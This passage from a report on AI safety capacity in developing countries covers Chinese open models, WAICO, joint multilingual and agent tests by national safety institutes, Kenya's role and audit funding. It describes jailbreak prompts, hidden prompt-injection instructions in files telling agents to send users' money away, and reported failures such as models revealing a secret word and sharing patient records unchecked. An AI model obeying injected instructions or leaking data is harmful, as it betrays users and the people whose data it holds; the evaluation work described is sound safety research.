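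Huawei and Alibaba rent out computing power from data centres abroad, including some in developing countries. Research teams can buy processing time from them much as they would from Amazon or Microsoft, and use it to test a model's safety or for commercial work such as training a sales chatbot. A government negotiating a large contract with Huawei should ask for the same processing time and testing rights as it would from Microsoft.

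#### What a team can do with the weights

Downloadable models such as DeepSeek's are the most useful thing Chinese companies offer safety researchers. The Hausa team could use one to find out why a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Hausa.

With the weights, the team could investigate this by first writing 100 dangerous requests and 100 harmless ones on the same subjects, each in English and Hausa. It would run the English requests through the model and record the numbers the model computes internally for each one. It would then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones using only those numbers. Finally, it would apply the same probe to the numbers from the Hausa requests.

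Suppose the model refuses 90 of the dangerous requests in English but only 40 in Hausa. If the probe still sorts 85 per cent of the Hausa requests correctly, the model seems to detect the danger but still comply, and more safety training in Hausa might help. If the probe sorts only about half of them correctly, no better than guessing, the model probably handles Hausa too poorly to interpret the requests and needs better Hausa data first. A weak result could also mean that the model represents danger differently in Hausa, which the team could check by training a second probe on Hausa requests.

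This would take one or two processors for a small model and many more for a large one. A flaw in DeepSeek's handling of Hausa might not exist in Claude's.

The weights don't show what data the developer used, which dangerous abilities it tested for or what it decided to ignore. Future access isn't guaranteed either. The 2025 governance plan promises an open flow only of "non-sensitive technical resources", so China could decide that its most capable models are sensitive. Researchers would keep the models they had already downloaded, but these would gradually become less like the ones people use.

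#### How safe the models are

A model that anyone can study can still be unsafe. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models were much easier to trick into answering harmful requests than American models. Because the center is part of a government that competes with China, a second opinion would be useful. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a university in Brazil or Kenya could test the models without permission from China or the United States.

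Banerjee and colleagues describe poor results in low-resource languages for both Chinese and Western models. Their study included Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and France's Mistral.

Weak safeguards are a bigger problem in an open model than in a closed one. OpenAI can correct a fault on its own servers for all its users at once. If DeepSeek publishes a corrected model, a clinic that installed the old version keeps the fault until somebody installs the new one. Anyone who wants harmful answers can also keep the old version or remove the safeguards from the new one.

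#### Who can see the data

Whether a Chinese model can send users' data to China, a common worry, depends mainly on where the model runs. The same applies to American models.

| How the researcher uses the model | Who may have access to the prompts | What the researcher can study |
|---|---|---|
| Through the developer's app or online service | The developer | Answers only |
| Downloaded, on rented processors | The cloud company | Answers and internal workings |
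| Downloaded, on the researcher's own computers | Nobody outside the team, if the computers are secure | Answers and internal workings |

For a study using real patients' questions, the best option is to run DeepSeek on the hospital's own server, if the hospital can afford it. This exposes less patient data than sending the questions to ChatGPT. Using DeepSeek's online service would give the company the same kind of access to the data as OpenAI would have had.

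### Universities and safety organisations

Fudan University in Shanghai hosts the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance and is involved in the Global AI Capacity Development Network, which links institutions in different countries. According to the centre's *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time!* (2026), members met at the Shanghai conference in July 2026. The forum included work on AI governance and sustainable development, with one discussion on capacity building and another on ethics and trust.

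A network like this could help the Hausa team find partners, which is often hard for people who can't travel to conferences. But taking part in discussions doesn't provide processors or salaries. A member in Lesotho or Pakistan that wants to use the network for safety research would need to find out whether it has money for experiments and whether members can choose the subject.

The centre's secretary-general, Yao Xu, has also discussed WAICO and safety governance on a programme by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. The programme included a discussion of whether the United States and China could both work with the new organisation. This question is diplomatically important for developing countries, but answering it would not help a health ministry determine whether its chatbot works.

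China also has organisations that specialise in AI safety, such as Concordia AI in Beijing, where a staff member helped write the *International AI Safety Report*. That experience could be very useful to a group in Nairobi or Jakarta that has only been asked to comment on such reports. Writing a report together would help most, with the local group choosing some of the questions.

The *Global Index for AI Safety*, which Chinese researchers produced, contains a mistake about Argentina's cybercrime unit. Such mistakes are a risk of studying other countries from a distance, and a co-author in Buenos Aires would very likely have caught this one.

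The joint laboratories in the 2025 governance plan could avoid this with good enough agreements. A good agreement would let the Hausa team design the tests and publish the results without needing approval, and would leave the processors in Nigeria when the project ends. A laboratory where Nigerians collect Hausa recordings and engineers in Shenzhen build a product would also be useful, but it would repeat the arrangement in which African hospitals supplied ultrasound scans for a study run from Barcelona.

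### Conditions, dependence and standards

Supporters of working with China often say that it offers access without political conditions. Some evidence supports this. WAICO is open to every state, and its treaty sets no membership criteria such as free elections or a particular kind of AI law. The 2025 governance plan emphasises respect for national sovereignty. Access to American AI looks less dependable by comparison, after the export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026.

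Conditions could still come later, even if a treaty sets none now. The Council has to approve each new member and will write most of the detailed rules. China can also change its terms for training, cloud services and future models, as the United States did. Of China's offers, only models that people have already downloaded are nearly impossible to take back.

The other main argument in favour is representation. At the opening of the conference, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that every nation needs "a seat at the table". Unlike the company programmes, WAICO gives its members a vote. Pakistan, which had complained at the UN's Global Dialogue about who writes the safety standards, was one of the first signatories.

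Pakistan also shows how hard it is to become independent with a powerful partner's help. *Pakistan joins new global AI body as founding member* (Ijaz, 2026) reports that the government has committed to investing $1 billion by 2030 in its own computing infrastructure and research, and has joined a China-backed initiative to strengthen national control over AI systems, data and infrastructure. If most of the equipment and models came from China, Pakistan would have more control over its data but would still depend on Chinese companies for repairs and updates. Buying everything from Microsoft would make it similarly dependent on Microsoft. Using open models that run on several kinds of hardware would reduce the dependence in both cases.

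The risk of surveillance is greater in some projects, such as the "smart cities" in which the 2025 governance plan promotes AI. These often have cameras and sensors connected to a central system. The plan also calls on governments to comply strictly with data and privacy protection, but this has little effect in countries that have no data protection rules. Without such rules, or a court willing to enforce them, a government can use a traffic management system to follow journalists. The legal limits on the government that buys the system matter more here than the supplier's nationality, and a partner that attaches no political conditions won't ask about those limits.

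Influence over standards is slower and harder to observe. WAICO's functions include coordinating technical standards, and *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by RCC, a communications body for former Soviet states, lists harmonising them first among the main functions. SESEC asks whether WAICO's open structure will lead to real pluralism or to members adopting Chinese standards by default. SESEC isn't neutral, since its sponsors want other countries to use European standards, but its question is fair. Most WAICO members have limited technical capacity, and a country without its own specialists will tend to accept whatever standard comes with the equipment.

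A common standard could improve safety. If 38 countries agreed on how to test a medical chatbot, the developer would have a strong reason to pass the test, and no ministry would have to write one alone. But the standard could do harm if it covered only the languages and dangers that matter to the people who wrote it. A Chinese standard that left out Hausa would be no better for a Hausa-speaking patient in Nigeria than an American one that did. WAICO's members could require every safety standard to include tests that local researchers write and run in the main languages of the countries using it. That would give China and the other wealthier members a reason to pay for those researchers.

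## Joint testing with foreign institutes, and who controls it

Government safety institutes in one international network have written and run tests together, with native speakers in several countries checking the answers. Staff from Kenya, the only African member, checked answers in Swahili for one test and wrote some of the tasks for the next, but there is no record of them running a model in either. If they didn't, how much that matters depends on why, and on whether Kenya could repeat the tests alone.

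### The three joint tests

The network started in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in late 2025. Adan and colleagues list ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count eleven. By October 2026 the network had published three joint tests.

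The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in November 2024, just before the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the pilot as a proof of concept. It used three benchmarks, including a version of the MMLU exam in 14 languages, on which the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. Other members gave "input", but the report doesn't name them, so outsiders can't tell whether an African institute helped interpret the results in African languages.

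The next test, in early 2025, checked whether chatbots' safeguards hold in languages other than English. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and Britain ran a separate part on cybersecurity, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers in the multilingual part gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, 699 English prompts and full or partial translations of them into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. Of the 699 prompts, 251 tried to trick the model into ignoring its instructions, and the rest concerned privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime.

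Another AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable. People who knew the language then checked the answers and overruled the judge when they disagreed. On average, 85.1 per cent of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's, though Vij and colleagues don't say which model was which. Results in other languages were mostly a little worse than in English. The tricks worked best outside English, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili at least one model gave acceptable answers to them only about half the time. Japanese has far more digital text than Swahili, so a shortage of text can't be the only cause.

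Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report on the third test, from July 2025, which examined AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It gave two unnamed models, a large closed one and a smaller open one, 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The agents worked with simulated tools, so no real money or data could go astray. There were three kinds of task:

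- The user openly asks for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. The agent passes only if it refuses.
- The user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page that the agent reads contains a hidden instruction, such as one to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passes if it doesn't carry out the hidden instruction.
- The user makes an ordinary request with a trap in it, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contains a password. The agent passes if it avoids the trap or asks what to do.

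The larger model passed 46 per cent of tasks on average and the smaller one 23 per cent. These pass rates make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't work the tools. In English, execution failed on about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. Some agents also noticed that the setting was artificial. One made up an identity for an American social security application and added a warning to use "such simulations" responsibly.

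Britain led the cybersecurity part, running two open models on 119 hacking puzzles with Australia and the EU's AI Office. With ten attempts at each puzzle and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the basic test could use almost 3 billion tokens per model. But the results became hardly more certain after five attempts, and neither model did much better with more than 1 million tokens per attempt. Five attempts with that lower limit would have cut the maximum token use by four-fifths and given nearly the same results, a useful saving for institutes with little money. Newer agents can work usefully for longer, so they would probably need a higher limit.

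Adan and colleagues recorded each institute's part in the tests. The table's last column includes the pilot and counts only model runs that the reports document.

| Institute | Multilingual and cyber test, early 2025 | Agent test, July 2025 | Tests in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led; ran the main multilingual tests | Led on fraud and leaks; ran the main tests | 3 |
| Britain | Led and ran the cyber tests | Led and ran the cyber tests | 3 |
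| Australia | Own tests in Mandarin | Own cyber tests; extra measures | 2 |
| Japan | Co-led; translations; own tests | Translation, checking and analysis | 1 |
| France | Cyber benchmark; checked French | New tasks; own tests | 1 |
| South Korea | Checked Korean | Own tests; checked Korean | 1 |
| EU AI Office | Comments | Ran cyber tests | 1 |
| United States | Comments on cyber analysis | Did not take part | 1 |
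| Canada | Checked Cantonese and Farsi | Checked Farsi; cyber analysis | 0 |
| Kenya | Checked Swahili | Ten new tasks; checked Swahili; cyber analysis | 0 |

### Kenya's institute and its work

Kenya may not have an AI safety institute. Segun and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no African country had a dedicated one. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) listed seven jurisdictions with such bodies, not including Kenya. However, it counted offices with other official names if they did similar work and represented their governments at international meetings.

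By that looser standard, Kenya now has one. The Swahili sections of both later test reports appear under the name "Kenya AISI", and the reports describe the participants as safety institutes and "government mandated offices". The Kenyan body is best described as a government office that acts as the country's safety institute in the network. Its permanent team seems to be very small, since both reports list the same four Kenyan contributors. Britain's institute had dozens of researchers and about £100 million to last until 2030.

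In the multilingual test, Singapore produced the answers, and the Kenyans checked them and wrote the analysis. Many answers mixed Swahili with English. One model said it wouldn't reveal a secret word, and then revealed it. Another answer began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"), but the judge recorded that the model hadn't refused. A team that couldn't read Swahili would probably have missed this.

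For the agent test, Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools for them. Besides the lead institutes, only Kenya's and France's contributed new tasks. In Swahili, the larger agent passed 50.6 per cent of all 156 tasks and the smaller one 19.9 per cent. The smaller one passed none of the 29 tasks in which a user openly asked it to leak sensitive information. The larger one sometimes shared patients' records "for research purposes" without checking who would receive them. The Swahili results combine Kenya's ten tasks with fraud tasks from existing benchmarks, so they don't show whether Kenya's tasks exposed different weaknesses.

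In the agent test, the Kenyans disagreed with the two AI judges about 40 per cent of the time. In the earlier multilingual test, people and the judge had disagreed on no more than 5 per cent of Swahili answers. Judging an agent is harder, because the judge has to follow every step the agent took. But some of the earlier agreement may have come from the people checking answers being able to see the judge's verdict. For the agent test, Singapore kept the verdicts on a separate sheet so that they wouldn't influence anyone.

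People disagreed with each other too. Australia's team passed the smaller agent on 12 per cent of the ordinary English requests, while Japan's passed what appears to be the same agent on 28 per cent, a difference of four tasks out of only 25. Unclear rules therefore probably explain some of the 40 per cent disagreement in Swahili, and a better judge wouldn't remove that part.

### Power, access, adequacy and independence

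Adan and colleagues developed a framework for working out who controls an evaluation. They call it PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence.

One of the two parts of power over a joint test is design authority, the power to decide what the test covers, how to score it and how to present the findings. A team can have only some of this authority. Kenya, for example, contributed content, but the scoring rules came from a Singapore-led framework.

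Such rules can change a result. In the agent test, the institutes had to consider whether sending a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name counts as a leak, and the answer could reasonably differ between Kenya and Japan. In the multilingual test, one prompt relied on T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* being under copyright, but the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt did not test what its writers intended there.

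Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, model access, data and money that a test needs. Under the coding rules, a team has it if nobody else can withdraw these resources at will during the project.

Access covers who may apply for resources that others provide, how long those resources last, and whether the team can run models itself or only work on somebody else's results. Adequacy means that a test is rigorous enough for its purpose and fits the place it is supposed to describe. A large English test translated badly into Swahili might be rigorous and still not fit. Independence is the ability to choose a target, run the test, publish the results and repeat the work without anyone's approval, and being named as an author doesn't count towards it.

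The two parts of power combine into four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Does the evaluator control the design? | Does it control the infrastructure? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | No, or only partly | No | Kenya in the agent test, where Singapore ran and scored its tasks |
| Dependent innovation | Yes | No | AfroBench, which African researchers designed and ran on company credits |
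| Constrained independence | Yes | Yes, or partly | SAfriSenti, which used university computers and paid cloud services |
| Execution without design | No | Yes | The EU AI Office in the agent test, which ran cyber tests designed by others |

"Extractive" is a harsh word for Kenya's part in the agent test, because Kenya chose some of the risks, wrote the tasks and interpreted the Swahili results. The word better suits the fetal ultrasound study, where African hospitals only supplied scans. The framework was designed to reveal this difference, and using one label for both cases hides it.

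To see how common these arrangements are, Adan and colleagues searched academic databases, policy reports and code repositories for African evaluations from November 2022 to December 2025. They found over 200 sources, assessed 47 in detail and kept 12 projects. Three researchers coded each project separately, then resolved their differences through discussion. The team also coded the roles of the ten institutes in the three joint tests, which gave 29 records because the United States missed the third.

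African teams led the design of eight of the 12 projects. Only two of the eight, SAfriSenti and Sunbird AI's speech recognition study, fully controlled their infrastructure, and they were the only two that Adan and colleagues rated as highly independent. None of the other six got more than a "partial" rating.

The joint tests suggest that poverty isn't the whole explanation. Canada set aside C$50 million for its institute but, like Kenya, has no documented model runs. In each test, the institutes in charge also ran the models. This is practical because running everything on one platform with the same settings makes languages easier to compare.

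### How well the ratings hold up

Adan and colleagues acknowledge that their finding about partial independence follows partly from their definitions. The more informative result is that only two of eight African-led teams had full control of their resources.

Sunbird's category depends on a single coding decision. Adan and colleagues counted its grant-funded processors as its own resource. If they had counted the processors as under outside control, Sunbird would move from constrained independence to dependent innovation.

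Sunbird's independence rating would also need review. Sunbird chose its own question, designed the study and published without restrictions, which is a fair argument for keeping the rating at "high", but the project would then be a counterexample to the paper's main finding. Lowering the rating to "partial" would preserve the finding, but only by applying the definition again, and would leave SAfriSenti as the only highly independent project of the 12. With so few cases, one debatable decision about grants can overturn the paper's main pattern or halve its list of independent projects.

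All the evidence comes from public documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than that of other participants. Kenya may have run models without anyone reporting it. The institutes may also have agreed to divide the work this way because Singapore already had a testing platform and Kenya had Swahili speakers. Adan and colleagues say they can't tell from their records whether the division was a choice or a constraint, and they plan to interview participants. Interviewing the four Kenyans would probably answer most of these questions.

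The framework also seems to underestimate what Kenya could do after the multilingual test. Adan and colleagues found no documented independence there and no right to repeat the evaluation. But Singapore put the prompts and scoring measures on Moonshot, its open-source testing platform, and anyone can download the two models. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 fits on one 80-gigabyte processor. At ten seconds per answer, all 699 Swahili prompts would take about two hours.

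Kenya could therefore repeat the Gemma half of that test, or try the same prompts on a newer open model, without asking anyone's permission. It would need a rented processor, someone who can run the software and a few days of checking by Swahili speakers. Repeating the agent test exactly would be much harder, because Seah and colleagues don't name the models and the larger one is closed.

### The paradox of participation

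In 2022 the researcher Marie-Therese Png described a "paradox of participation" in AI governance, in which people from the Global South formally take part but others set the priorities and allocate the resources. Their presence can make a process look more representative than it is. Adan and colleagues see the same paradox in evaluation. A reader who sees four Kenyan names on a report might assume that Kenya helped decide what counted as harm, but it had only a limited say in that decision.

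A reasonable reply is that institutes learn through small roles. Few organisations begin by leading an international test, and someone who has checked hundreds of answers will write better tasks. The joint tests offer some support for this. France, South Korea and the EU AI Office have no documented model runs in the early 2025 test, but all three ran models in the agent test a few months later. Kenya moved from checking answers to designing tasks.

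However, Canada's role hardly changed, and Japan went from running its own tests to translating and checking. Institutes apparently took whatever roles suited each test, with no fixed path from small jobs to large ones. The skills also differ, since checking Swahili answers teaches people to recognise bad ones but not to set up an agent with 132 simulated tools.

The learning argument also depends on a further test, but more than a year after July 2025, the network had not published another joint exercise. If Kenya has the same role in the next one, the argument will be much weaker.

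Adan and colleagues propose that each participant lead the testing for at least one type of harm or family of tasks, including the scoring, and get direct access to the models. Participants should also be able to publish separately and keep using the data. Fraud is the obvious choice for Kenya. The Kenyan team could write the tasks, decide what counts as a pass, and run the models itself. Singapore could then repeat a sample of the runs to check them, much as Australia and Japan ran their own versions of Singapore's tests.

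This would be a lot of work for four people. Singapore had 12 authors on the agent report and Britain had 11. A Kenyan team that had to manage eight translations and answer questions from every other institute might have no time for its own research. The network could start with a smaller strand in only English and Swahili, and pay for one or two engineers in Nairobi to run it.

Languages with no institute in the network are in a weaker position than Swahili. In the agent test, the AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Telugu and Hindi are Indian languages, and India has a safety institute but isn't in the network. If India joined, the network would have native speakers, and probably programmers, for both languages.

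### Assessing systems already in use

The joint tests examine models in simulated settings, so they miss the deployment risks that Orembo wants researchers to study first. Galdon Clavell and Magaard complain that none of the institutes has a mandate to monitor systems after deployment.

Their own organisation, Eticas, works on such systems. It and the German development agency GIZ have carried out 13 assessments in Sub-Saharan Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, covering farming, climate and disaster response, energy, public services and language technology. The partners published their method in 2024 and updated it in 2026, so other organisations can use it.

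These assessments were "light-touch", and Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't call them audits. Eticas adapted the method to what GIZ's programme needed instead of using its full procedure. More generally, they write that funding conditions have prevented Eticas from using a consistent method. So even a well-established Western evaluator may lack full control over the design of its work. An African partner that joined such an assessment would have to deal with both the funder's priorities and Eticas's method.

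One of Eticas's full audits, outside the GIZ series, shows how control can matter at each stage. In 2019 Eticas began examining a Latin American government's system for predicting which children were at risk. The system scored 3.9 million children using 280 variables from seven official sources, including school records. Eticas found that it worked in practice as a poverty detector and often scored children who were not in its training data.

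Auditors of such a system also need to check how common the danger is, because a model that sounds accurate can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose, with invented rates, that 1 per cent of the 3.9 million children are in danger, and that the model flags 90 per cent of them and 10 per cent of the others. It would flag about 35,000 children who are in danger and 386,000 who are not.

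| | In danger | Not in danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 39,000 | 3,861,000 | 3,900,000 |
| Flagged by the model | 35,100 | 386,100 | 421,200 |

Only about 8 per cent of the flagged children would be in danger, so social workers would have to visit about 12 families to find one child who needed help. If the model mainly detects poverty, most of the unnecessary visits would be to poor families.

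Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but nobody released it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard published some of the findings in 2026 without naming the country. Eticas had enough access to find serious faults. A right to publish would have helped families in that country more than extra computing power, because they still can't tell from the published findings whether the system scored their children.

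The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned Eticas to audit Robot Laura, which predicts when hospital patients in Brazil are about to get worse. In this case, the two organisations published the audit, in 2021. It identified gaps in the protection of patients' data. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want development funders to make independent evaluation a condition of funding. This is sensible, provided the contract also guarantees publication.

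A local university can do the evaluation. Since 2021, GobLab, at the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez in Chile, has worked on bias and transparency assessments of more than a dozen models that public bodies use. It publishes summaries instead of full audit reports, so outsiders can't check everything. But it has worked on about as many assessments as Eticas did with GIZ, and the experience stays at a Chilean university. GIZ could pay universities in Kenya or Indonesia to lead its next assessments using the published method, with Eticas advising on the first few.

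## Cooperation among developing countries and through the United Nations

Kenya's four-person team would struggle to lead an international test alone, but it could share the work with teams in other developing countries. Governments in Southeast Asia have set up a network for this kind of cooperation, and African researchers have proposed an institute for their continent. The United Nations now has a scientific panel and a yearly meeting on AI that are open to people from every region. So far these efforts have produced many more declarations than safety tests.

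### What countries can share

Countries could share processors, but they would need a rule about who uses them first. The thirteen processors that a team needs to run a trillion-parameter model cost $260,000 to $390,000. If ten countries split the bill equally, each would pay $26,000 to $39,000 and could use the machine for about five weeks a year. This is enough for many studies, but all ten would probably want the machine in the same month, just after a developer released a new model.

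Test prompts are easy to copy but take a lot of work to translate. If ten countries each wrote 100 prompts about local dangers, each in its own language, using all 1,000 in every country would require 9,000 translations. The countries could instead share their software and scoring rules, and translate only the ten most useful prompts from each country. That would require 900 translations, and each country would still have its full set of prompts about local dangers.

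Countries can also share engineers, who are scarcer than native speakers. A joint team could run the tests while people in each country check the answers. But Singapore and Kenya already divide the work this way. To avoid repeating that division, members would need to take turns designing the tests and send their own staff to the joint team.

Joint bargaining could bring the largest gains. A developer can easily ignore a university in northern Nigeria, but ten governments that buy cloud services together could ask for early access to models and a written right to publish results. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review essay on global AI governance, Chesterman (2026) argues that states still have great power over markets, infrastructure and the companies themselves, even though a few companies decide what to build and when to release it.

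Latin American and Caribbean countries already buy vaccines jointly through a fund at the Pan American Health Organization. Joint bargaining over AI would be harder. Vaccine buyers mostly want a lower price and can often turn to another manufacturer, but only OpenAI can give early access to its next model. A group would also lose much of its bargaining power if one member signed a separate contract.

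Cooperation takes staff time too. If 11 countries each send two people to four three-day meetings a year, they use 264 working days, more than one full-time researcher could work in a year. Kenya, which already belongs to the network of safety institutes and has signed the WAICO treaty, has very few specialists to send to their meetings. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, whose book Chesterman reviews, sees some advantage in many overlapping bodies, because they can try different approaches and learn from each other. Chesterman finds this optimistic. It is especially optimistic for small countries, which may have to send the same person to every body.

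### Southeast Asia's safety network

On 26 October 2025, leaders of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) adopted a declaration creating the ASEAN AI Safety Network. Digital Policy Alert's *Declaration on the Establishment of an ASEAN AI Safety Network* lists ten of ASEAN's 11 members as having adopted it, omitting Timor-Leste, which joined ASEAN at the same summit.

The ASEAN AI Safety Network is voluntary and non-binding, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. It is meant to share knowledge, coordinate research and help members develop safeguards. The declaration also includes civil society groups and universities in this work. CADE does not list testing among the network's functions, though coordinating research could include it. ASEAN leaders left the operating rules and funding to their ministers.

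Malaysia led the ASEAN AI Safety Network project. The US-ASEAN Business Council described a plan for a permanent secretariat there, directed by a council of senior ASEAN officials. In January 2026 the region's digital ministers endorsed the declaration, and Malaysia's minister announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur (Bernama, *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur*, 2026). The network doesn't seem to have published a budget, staff numbers or test results since then.

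ASEAN's other recent work on AI has mostly been about using it. In June 2026 Indonesia urged members to develop a joint framework for governing AI and warned that unequal access could widen the gaps between them, according to Awani's *Indonesia gesa ASEAN bangunkan rangka kerja tadbir urus AI bersama* (2026). In November ASEAN leaders adopted a declaration on helping small businesses use AI. Asianet Newsable's *ASEAN Leaders Back New AI Declaration to Boost MSME Digital Growth* describes its main aims as affordable tools, better connections and training. The training should teach business owners to assess AI's risks, but it doesn't pay researchers to measure them.

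Singapore, which chairs ASEAN next, plans to promote shared AI tools and easier movement of data between countries (Baharudin, 2026, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*). AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, already publishes one such tool, SEA-LION, a family of open models for Southeast Asian languages. Researchers in Manila or Hanoi could use these models to study why safeguards fail in their own languages.

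#### Offers from China and Japan

Larger countries also want to work with ASEAN on safety. Officials from China and all 11 ASEAN members met in Nanning, China, in September 2026 and discussed regional rules on AI ethics and safety. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam seeks to build safe AI future with China, ASEAN* (2026) reports that Vietnam's deputy science minister, Hoang Minh, proposed joint research and shared methods for assessing risk. He also wanted tests to take account of each country's languages and culture. Two months later, Japan's prime minister announced a partnership with ASEAN on AI safety and security, according to *ASEAN* (2026) from Sputnik Việt Nam, a Russian state news service.

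ASEAN's members have not all chosen the same partners. Five signed the WAICO treaty at the ceremony in Shanghai, according to The Business Times' *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses*, and Brunei and Vietnam signed later that month. The article attributes the members' different choices to their differing development needs, rules and technology partners, and describes no clear division into camps.

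If China and Japan each bring their own tests, ASEAN's researchers may end up checking translations for both. The secretariat in Kuala Lumpur could prevent this by writing one test procedure and asking both partners to use it. This would give ASEAN authority over the tests' design and might take only a few specialists. It would also be a practical response to Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, who said in November that technology corporations must not dictate how AI develops (The Star, *Stronger AI safeguards needed*, 2026).

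### India, Latin America and BRICS

India's AI Safety Institute is a national body, but it has made more visible progress than ASEAN's network. It coordinates work by universities and other partners. The government safety programme it belongs to has chosen at least 13 research projects, including work on detecting deepfakes, measuring bias and making models forget data.

The programme is small compared with India's overall spending on AI. In 2024 the cabinet approved about 103.7 billion rupees for the IndiaAI Mission. In the official breakdown, 45.6 billion goes to computing and 205 million (about $2.5 million), or 0.2 per cent of the total, goes to safety.

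India could help its neighbours at little extra cost, because a safety test in Bengali would also be useful in Bangladesh, and one in Tamil in Sri Lanka. Researchers from those countries should write some of the prompts, since a test about Indian hospitals or banks may miss dangers in the other two countries.

Latin America doesn't seem to have a regional safety network like ASEAN's. Its best-known joint AI project is Latam-GPT, a language model that Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence developed with partners in about 15 countries. The project started with roughly $550,000, which shows that countries in the region can pool data and expertise on a modest budget. The same partners could also do safety research by testing how Latam-GPT and its foreign competitors fail in the region's languages.

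BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a statement on AI governance at its 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro. The leaders supported a central role for the UN. BRICS has no permanent secretariat, so any joint testing would depend on its members' own institutes.

| Body | Who takes part | Money and staff | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN AI Safety Network | Ten states adopted the declaration | Secretariat in Kuala Lumpur; no figures known | Declaration; no tests known |
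| India's AI Safety Institute | Indian universities and other partners | About $2.5 million for the wider safety programme | Research projects on deepfakes, bias and other subjects |
| Latam-GPT | Partners in about 15 countries | About $550,000 at the start | A language model |
| BRICS | Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and newer members | No permanent secretariat | Statement on AI governance |

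### What the New Delhi summit agreed

About 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026. They included China, the United States and Britain, although the last two had refused to sign the Paris declaration a year earlier. The New Delhi declaration is voluntary and deals mainly with access to AI, skills and economic growth, which probably made it easier to sign.

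The most practical safety idea was the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices. This could save the Hausa team from writing its own test software. The team would still need model access, Hausa prompts and salaries, and the declaration doesn't oblige anyone to provide them.

Several leading AI companies also made voluntary commitments at the summit to share anonymised information about how people use AI and to strengthen their tests across languages and cultures. The commitment on testing is close to what researchers in developing countries have asked for, but companies can still choose the languages, write the prompts and decide what to publish.

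If the companies published the languages they tested, the number of prompts in each and the failure rates, others could easily check whether they have kept the promise. Governments could ask for these figures before the next summit, which Switzerland is due to host in 2027.

### A safety institute for Africa

The most detailed regional plan is African. Segun and colleagues propose five steps:

- base AI rules on human rights and involve the communities that AI affects
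- create an African AI safety institute
- teach people about AI through online courses, schools and the media
- build an early-warning system for AI-driven disinformation, with benchmarks for more than 25 African languages
- hold an annual African Union (AU) forum on AI safety and security

The institute would test models built in Africa, study risks on the continent and help governments respond to them. It would also represent African priorities abroad and try to get enough computing power to test frontier models. The African Hub in Cape Town, a university centre, now does some of this research, but African governments haven't given it authority to test systems or speak for them.

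#### Benchmarks in more than 25 languages

Segun and colleagues want the proposed benchmarks mainly to measure how well the early-warning system works in different languages. The results might show, for example, how often it detects a false story in Oromo that could lead to violence. A clinic couldn't use those results to find out whether its AI assistant gives dangerous advice in Oromo. The institute would also need tests for AI assistants, which the same speakers could write.

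The warning system would look for deepfakes and organised disinformation on social media, messaging services and radio, and alert journalists, communities and the authorities. A government with early access to the warnings could label a true report of election fraud as AI disinformation and have it removed. Segun and colleagues warn that many African leaders have a poor record of tolerating opposition, and they describe activists' fears about police use of facial recognition in Uganda.

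This doesn't make the system a bad idea, but it should have strict limits. It could monitor only public posts, release its warnings to everyone at the same time and give governments no information about who wrote a post. A university or a group of journalists would be a safer operator than an interior ministry.

#### What it might cost

Segun and colleagues don't estimate the cost, but sending 1,000 prompts in each of 25 languages to ten models would cost about $15,000 if every exchange cost 6 cents, as in the earlier Hausa example. Checking the answers would cost far more. If three speakers each spent two minutes on every answer, the work would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 people working full-time for a year. Checking a fifth of the answers would take about three people.

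At the Cape Town fellowship's rate of $3,000 a month, 20 researchers and three full-time checkers would cost $828,000 a year. Adding the 13 processors and the model fees brings the first-year cost to between $1.1 million and $1.2 million. Doubling the higher figure to allow for rent, servers, travel and administration gives $2.4 million, about the same as India's initial safety budget. If the AU's 55 members split the cost equally, each would pay about $44,000.

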